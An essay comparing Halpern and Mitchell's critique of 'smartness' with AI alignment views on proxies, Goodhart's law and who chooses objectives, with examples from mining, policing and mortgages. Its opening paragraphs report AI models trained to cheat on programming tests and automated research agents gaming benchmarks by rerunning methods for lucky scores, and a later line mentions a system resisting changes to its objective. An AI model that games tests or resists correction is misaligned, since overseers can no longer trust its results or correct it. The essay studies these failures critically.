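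Developers can also write down principles and train a model to follow them. For *It's Just a Small Weapon* (2026), researchers did this with gpt-oss-20b, a small OpenAI model that anyone can download. They then trained it on programming tasks that rewarded cheating, and tested it on tasks it could pass only by cheating, because the tests contradicted the instructions. The earlier training on rules or values didn't prevent the cheating. Because the researchers rewarded cheating deliberately, the result is a warning about mixing principles with a badly chosen reward, and doesn't show that principles fail when the reward is sound.

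### Problems with and without a score

AI agents can already work on some of these problems. In August 2026, Chen, Wen and Kirchner reported in *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures* that agents built on Claude Opus 4.8 had reduced ten failures in small open models, including deception and sycophancy (agreeing with users instead of telling them the truth). The agents proposed training methods, tried each one for about half an hour and built on those that raised scores on three to five benchmarks. For all ten failures, the best method also improved results on a benchmark the agents never saw.

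Anthropic reports that the agents closed 85 percent of the gap between the original model and a perfect score on deception, while human researchers closed 20 percent. But the humans couldn't revise their ideas after seeing results. The agents' figure is also the best of about 150 attempts, so it is probably too high for the same reason as the engineer's 3.55.

Chen and colleagues took precautions against Goodhart's law. They combined the benchmarks so that a method with no improvement on one of them scored zero overall. This mattered because methods that agents developed on a single benchmark didn't carry over to others. A monitor detected cheating in 39 of 1,601 methods, mostly by agents that re-ran the same method hoping to get a better score by chance.

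The best methods also made the models worse at following instructions, which the safety scores didn't measure. This happened in all ten cases, with drops of 9.5 to 12 points in five of them. The models all passed the check for lost abilities, but it could reliably catch only drops of more than about 11 to 13 points. Because performance fell in every case, the decline still looks more like a real effect than chance.

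Models do much worse at judging which research is worth doing, where no such benchmarks exist. In *TASTE*, also from August 2026, Baig, Joren and Benton had ten safety researchers rate AI-written research proposals from 1 to 5, discuss them in pairs and revise their ratings. They kept 92 pairs of proposals in which a researcher had confidently rated one at least 2 points above the other. The best model, Claude Fable 5, chose the same proposal as the researcher 60 percent of the time, and no other model was clearly better than chance. Baig and colleagues estimate that human experts would agree with the researcher 77 percent of the time, based on ratings from others who hadn't discussed the proposals with that researcher.

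The 77 percent applies only to clear cases. Before the discussions and the filtering, researchers agreed 53 percent of the time. The models gave too much weight to how well a proposal answered the question that had prompted it, despite instructions not to. When Baig and colleagues hid the question, accuracy rose by 17 points on the 18 pairs that shared a question. Developers could train a model to match the ratings more closely, but the ratings are ten people's opinions. A system that optimized hard for them might learn to please those people without getting better at recognizing good research.

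## Where the two accounts disagree

Halpern and Mitchell agree with alignment researchers that optimization doesn't determine its own goals and that every measure leaves something out. LaCroix (2026), in *Relative Principals, Pluralistic Alignment, and the Structural Value Alignment Problem*, finds proxies at every stage of an AI system's development. Developers use a task to represent a real problem, an objective to represent what people want, and a set of test questions to represent the situations the system will meet.

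The two accounts disagree about how to interpret the gap between a measure and a goal. Halpern and Mitchell don't discuss AI alignment, so any view attributed to them on how to set an AI system's objective is an inference.

### Is there a goal for the objective to match?

An objective can be misspecified only if somebody had a goal that it should have matched. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's website model includes such a goal, and the designers go wrong by leaving part of it out of the objective. The gold mine at Malartic looks like an example of the same mistake, with damage to the land left out.

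Halpern and Mitchell instead treat the waste as a result of the mine working normally. They report that Canadian mines produced about 183 tons of gold in 2018, 88 percent more than in 2009, although the ore had become poorer. A geologist leads the site's reclamation, so the company is aware of the waste. The company's obligations also cover the land. According to page 147, it can extend its right to mine only if it shows that more ore exists and that further mining is likely to benefit the surrounding communities, environment and economy.

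That condition is awkward for both accounts. It shows that a government can include environmental requirements in a mine's terms, a possibility Halpern and Mitchell make little of. An alignment researcher can say that the condition was never built into the software, but the company presumably wants the software to work as it does and sees no error to correct. Comparing mines would help decide between the accounts. If waste falls sharply wherever owners have to pay for it, "misspecified objective" fairly describes the other mines. If owners usually persuade governments to weaken the charges, Halpern and Mitchell have the better description.

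Alignment researchers also disagree among themselves about whether people have a goal that a system could learn. In *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024) criticize the common assumption that human values amount to preferences, which a developer can express as a single score. They think a single score can work for buying groceries or planning a trip, because most people know roughly how much quality they would give up for a lower price. It works badly when someone has to choose between a career and caring for a parent, because that person may think neither option is better but not consider them equal either. People's preferences also change, and a system that optimizes for what someone wants today may influence what that person wants tomorrow.

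Zhi-Xuan and colleagues also reject the usual description of training on human feedback as recovering people's preferences. The people who compare answers usually judge how well each one follows instructions or whether it is harmless, rather than which one they would want for themselves, so the training doesn't recover anyone's "true reward function."

The economist John Harsanyi gave an argument in 1955 for a single goal for a whole society. Suppose that everyone, including the AI system, ranks uncertain outcomes consistently enough for a utility function to represent the ranking, and that everyone has the same beliefs. Suppose also that the system prefers one outcome to another whenever every person does. Harsanyi proved that the system's utility function must then be a weighted sum of everyone's:

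U(x) = w₁U₁(x) + w₂U₂(x) + … + wₙUₙ(x)

Harsanyi's theorem doesn't determine how much weight each person's utility should get, though he argued separately for equal weights. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues doubt the theorem's assumption that each person can rank everything. They also doubt that anyone can compare one person's utility with another's without a further moral argument.

Developers combine people's choices more crudely. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues cite a 2024 proof that standard training on many people's comparisons amounts to a Borda count, a voting method that awards points by rank. Suppose three of five people rank three answers A, B, C, and the other two rank them B, C, A. With two points for first place and one for second, B gets 7 points, A gets 6 and C gets 2. B wins, although three of the five prefer A to B. Even when everyone's wishes are measured correctly, the winner depends on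 the voting rule, which someone has to choose.

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues cite Hayek, one of the main figures in Halpern's history, when they argue that a single AI system couldn't gather enough information to satisfy everyone's preferences. Halpern and Mitchell also doubt that anyone can see the whole of society, but they object that Hayek's market eliminates any difference that doesn't show up in a price (p. 221). Zhi-Xuan and colleagues propose that people negotiate standards for each kind of AI system, much as self-driving cars should follow the rules of the road. Developers would still have a target, but people would have to agree on it first.

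The usual alignment account is therefore strongest for narrow tasks. Researchers could test how much further it extends by asking people to reconsider the same hard choices with more time and information. A system would have much more to learn from answers that settle than from answers that keep changing with the wording of the question. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues expect better information to help only partly, because some people come to value different things without learning any new facts.

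### Does failure lead to repair or to more of the same?

In March 2017 Halpern visited a lithium plant in Chile's Atacama Desert. The company, SQM, leaves brine to evaporate in the sun for almost a year, until lithium salt remains. The process uses hardly any chemicals but a lot of water, and the brine is home to flamingos, shrimp and unusual bacteria. SQM's technical manager assured the visitors that better evaporation capture and desalination would reduce the damage. Halpern and Mitchell report that not all environmentalists believe him.

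The manager's answer fits Halpern and Mitchell's account of failure as an occasion for learning, but it could also be right. If the plant used half as much water, the flamingos would be better off, whatever anyone thought of the manager's outlook. Halpern and Mitchell have a stronger case if no amount of damage would lead the company to produce less lithium.

Alignment researchers usually treat a failed proxy as a fault to repair. They can cite Epoch AI's hand grading as a better measure, since it revealed a gap between GPT-6.2 Astra and Claude Fable 5.2 that the group's benchmark index did not show. A reader of Halpern and Mitchell might instead expect developers to raise the new score until it also stops being useful. This is an inference, because Halpern and Mitchell don't discuss these tests.

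LaCroix makes a similar point about benchmarks, citing work by Ravit Dotan and Smitha Milli. Once a type of model does well on a popular benchmark, researchers have a reason to build more models of that type, and its lead grows. They may then see the benchmark that somebody chose as a natural definition of progress.

LaCroix goes further, concluding that for sufficiently complex goals, nobody can measure misalignment even in principle. The argument is that anyone who could reliably measure the gap between a proxy and the real goal could use that measurement to design a better proxy, so the problem wouldn't exist. This conclusion is too strong, because a measure can be good enough to reveal a gap and still be too slow or expensive to train on. Epoch's staff found the gap between the two models without a perfect definition of good work. LaCroix could still rightly object that if developers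 trained models on such grades, the grades would become another proxy.

The two accounts make different predictions. If developers are repairing faults, later measures should leave smaller gaps, and developers should sometimes respond to a bad result by holding a system back or dropping a goal. If failure mainly keeps optimization going, bad results should mostly lead to more data, more tests and another release. A count of what developers did after failed tests would be better evidence than any single case.

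Halpern and Mitchell describe one case in which a failure did change the goal. Canadian loggers had replaced mixed forests with uniform plantations, and the new trees failed to thrive. The forest scientist Suzanne Simard investigated the soil and concluded that trees exchange carbon and other substances through networks of fungi. She and her colleagues advise loggers to spare the best-connected trees, protect the soil and replant several species. Loggers who follow this advice still harvest wood, but it is no longer their only goal. Because Simard relied on genetic testing and satellite data, Halpern and Mitchell treat her work as a better kind of smartness rather than an alternative to it.

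### Who should choose the objective?

In *Rethinking Smartness*, a blog post from February 2023, Halpern and Mitchell write that some advocates imagine smartness could "replace politics". In this vision, technology would automatically combine a huge number of individual perspectives and achieve what democracy only promises. Halpern and Mitchell don't name anyone who believes this, so it's hard to tell how common the view is.

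In the coda of *The Smartness Mandate*, Halpern and Mitchell say that the economists Hayek, George Stigler and Milton Friedman saw voting as a crude approximation of the choices people make when they buy things. Halpern and Mitchell don't think smartness has to follow this precedent, because a system can also combine judgments that have no price, as Wikipedia does.

LaCroix also treats the choice of objective as political, but starts from the principal-agent problem in economics, where a principal hands a task to an agent, as shareholders do when they appoint a manager. LaCroix treats the AI system as the agent and describes three ways this can go wrong. The objective may not match what the principal wants, the principal may be unable to check what the system does, or the system may serve one group of people at the expense of another.

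Predictive policing illustrates all three. A police department wants less crime, but its software can only learn from recorded arrests, which partly reflect where officers already go. Suppose two districts have equal crime, but six patrols work in the north and four in the south. Each patrol makes five arrests a month, so the records show 30 arrests in the north and 20 in the south. If the department moves one patrol a month to the district with more arrests, all ten are in the north after four moves. Recorded arrests in the south fall to zero, although crime there hasn't changed.

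Better data would fix the first problem, but it wouldn't let residents inspect the software, and it wouldn't show whether they wanted more patrols or, say, better street lighting. LaCroix concludes that alignment is mainly a matter of governance. Regulators and liability law could influence which objectives companies choose, audits and incident reports could show outsiders what systems do, and public consultation could give affected people a say. The paper is more useful for locating a problem than for showing that a remedy works, because LaCroix doesn't test any of these institutions.

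Technical choices can also be political without appearing so. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues point out that if most of the people rating a model's answers don't notice certain kinds of discrimination, a model trained on their ratings will probably cause harm. A developer could instead choose raters from the groups most exposed to the harm, or give copyright holders a veto over copied stories. A developer could also train the same model on ratings from two different groups to test whether changing the raters matters more than improving the training method.

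Halpern and Mitchell would probably welcome LaCroix's emphasis on power, but they might be wary of the remedy. LaCroix wants people to manage misalignment continuously and to build "systems resilient to divergence", meaning systems that people can correct and contest. This sounds rather like the permanent management that Halpern and Mitchell criticize under the name of resilience. An important difference is that LaCroix also asks whose interests determine whether a system should exist at all, a question that smart city managers seldom reach on Halpern and Mitchell's account.

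Technical work still matters. Halpern and Mitchell mention that algorithms helped critics prove to the US Supreme Court that politicians in North Carolina had gerrymandered the state, drawing its voting districts for their own advantage. They seem to mean *Rucho v. Common Cause* (2019), in which the majority agreed that the maps were highly partisan but ruled that federal courts couldn't intervene. People with authority still had to decide how to respond to what the calculations showed.

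### What could a builder or regulator do with the critique?

Halpern and Mitchell call their alternative "biopolitical learning consensus" and present it in the coda (pages 219 to 229). Biopolitics is the government of people's lives across whole populations. They accept that people need computer systems to cope with problems such as climate change. But they think no single group can define what counts as reason, so the design of these systems has to stay open to different ideas of reasoning and learning.

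Halpern and Mitchell connect this to an old complaint about democracy. The political theorists Carl Schmitt and Leo Strauss thought that a democracy respecting every view would either talk forever or have to suspend its own rules to reach a decision. Halpern and Mitchell reply that a smart system makes decisions without treating any of them as final, and that a democracy could do the same. A regulator could apply this fairly directly, for example by letting a system's license expire unless the people the system affects have had a chance to object.

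An alignment researcher would point out that some decisions can't be revised. Voters can remove a government at the next election, but a developer can't recall a model's weights after thousands of people have downloaded them. Russell also argues that a system certain of its objective may have no reason to let anyone change it. The coda assumes that people will be able to correct their machines, and much alignment research is about how to ensure they can.

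The authors also want smartness to leave room for history and memory. They discuss Patricio Guzmán's 2010 film about the Atacama, in which astronomers study ancient light while women search the same desert for the remains of relatives whom Pinochet's regime killed. The film is moving but gives engineers little practical guidance.

Halpern and Mitchell's account of American mortgages is more useful. Lenders began using credit scores in mortgage applications in the early 1990s. They treated scores below 660 as subprime and could charge riskier borrowers more instead of refusing them. Many subprime loans went to people of color, whose communities banks had long excluded through redlining. A lender who saw only the score couldn't see that history. Before approving a scoring system, a regulator could ask whom lenders used to refuse and whether the score now makes the same people pay more. Halpern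 and Mitchell don't propose this rule, but it follows naturally from their example.

Reviewers have found the positive proposal unclear. The philosopher Evan Selinger (2023), in *It's Not What You Think*, says that after three readings he still wasn't sure how the authors want people to embrace "learning processes that take place largely within computer systems". That phrase comes from their description of the smartness mandate. Their own proposal, on the same page, says "at least partly" instead of "largely". The correction doesn't help much, because they don't say which part should stay with people. Selinger also complains that the book has too few clear examples, though he makes an exception for Hudson Yards, a New York development whose protections against floods and attacks serve those who can afford to live there.

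The media theorist Jussi Parikka, reviewing the book for *Leonardo*, calls it excellent and thinks it could work as the start of a design brief, but says it doesn't always state its positions in the clearest terms. Since he admires the book and still makes the same complaint as a frustrated reader, the fault is probably in the book.

Its most practical advice comes just before the coda, on page 218. Halpern and Mitchell suggest first choosing the services people want to keep going through a crisis, such as fair health care or food during a pandemic, and then working out how smart tools could support those services. For instance, they would keep tracking COVID-19 infections to find and help the communities that suffer most. This is close to what a careful alignment researcher would recommend, since it means settling the goal before optimizing.

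It is harder to say what would count as evidence against the critique. If a smart system fails, the failure becomes material for the next version, and any repair by engineers counts as more optimization. The authors see part of this difficulty. On pages 31 and 32, they write that critique is "already central to smartness", because people who keep optimizing must stay dissatisfied with the present, and advocates can always promise that the next version will be fairer. This explains why they don't just list injustices, but it doesn't answer the objection. Their book could itself become useful feedback for the next smart city, and Parikka's remark about a design brief suggests how.

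Some of their narrower claims are easier to test, such as the one on page 15 that smartness responds "in essentially the same way" to terrorism, bad mortgages, energy shortages and hurricanes. Someone could list recent crises and count how often the main response was more sensors and software. The crash of 2008 also led to new banking laws in the United States, which is some evidence against a single response. If they replied that those laws weren't part of smartness, their claim would be true by definition.

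Simard's work on forests suggests a better test of whether a repair escapes the smartness mandate. Halpern and Mitchell approve of her work although it depends on sensors and large amounts of data, so they can't object to every repair that uses more computing. They seem to care whether people can change what the system protects. They could say that a repair escapes the mandate whenever the people affected can change the goal or stop the project. Enough projects of that kind would then count against their claim that smartness blocks such choices.

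Alignment researchers can make the same mistake, because they can blame any bad outcome on a misspecified objective after the fact. Their claims are stronger when they commit to them in advance, as Gao and colleagues did with their formula for overoptimization.
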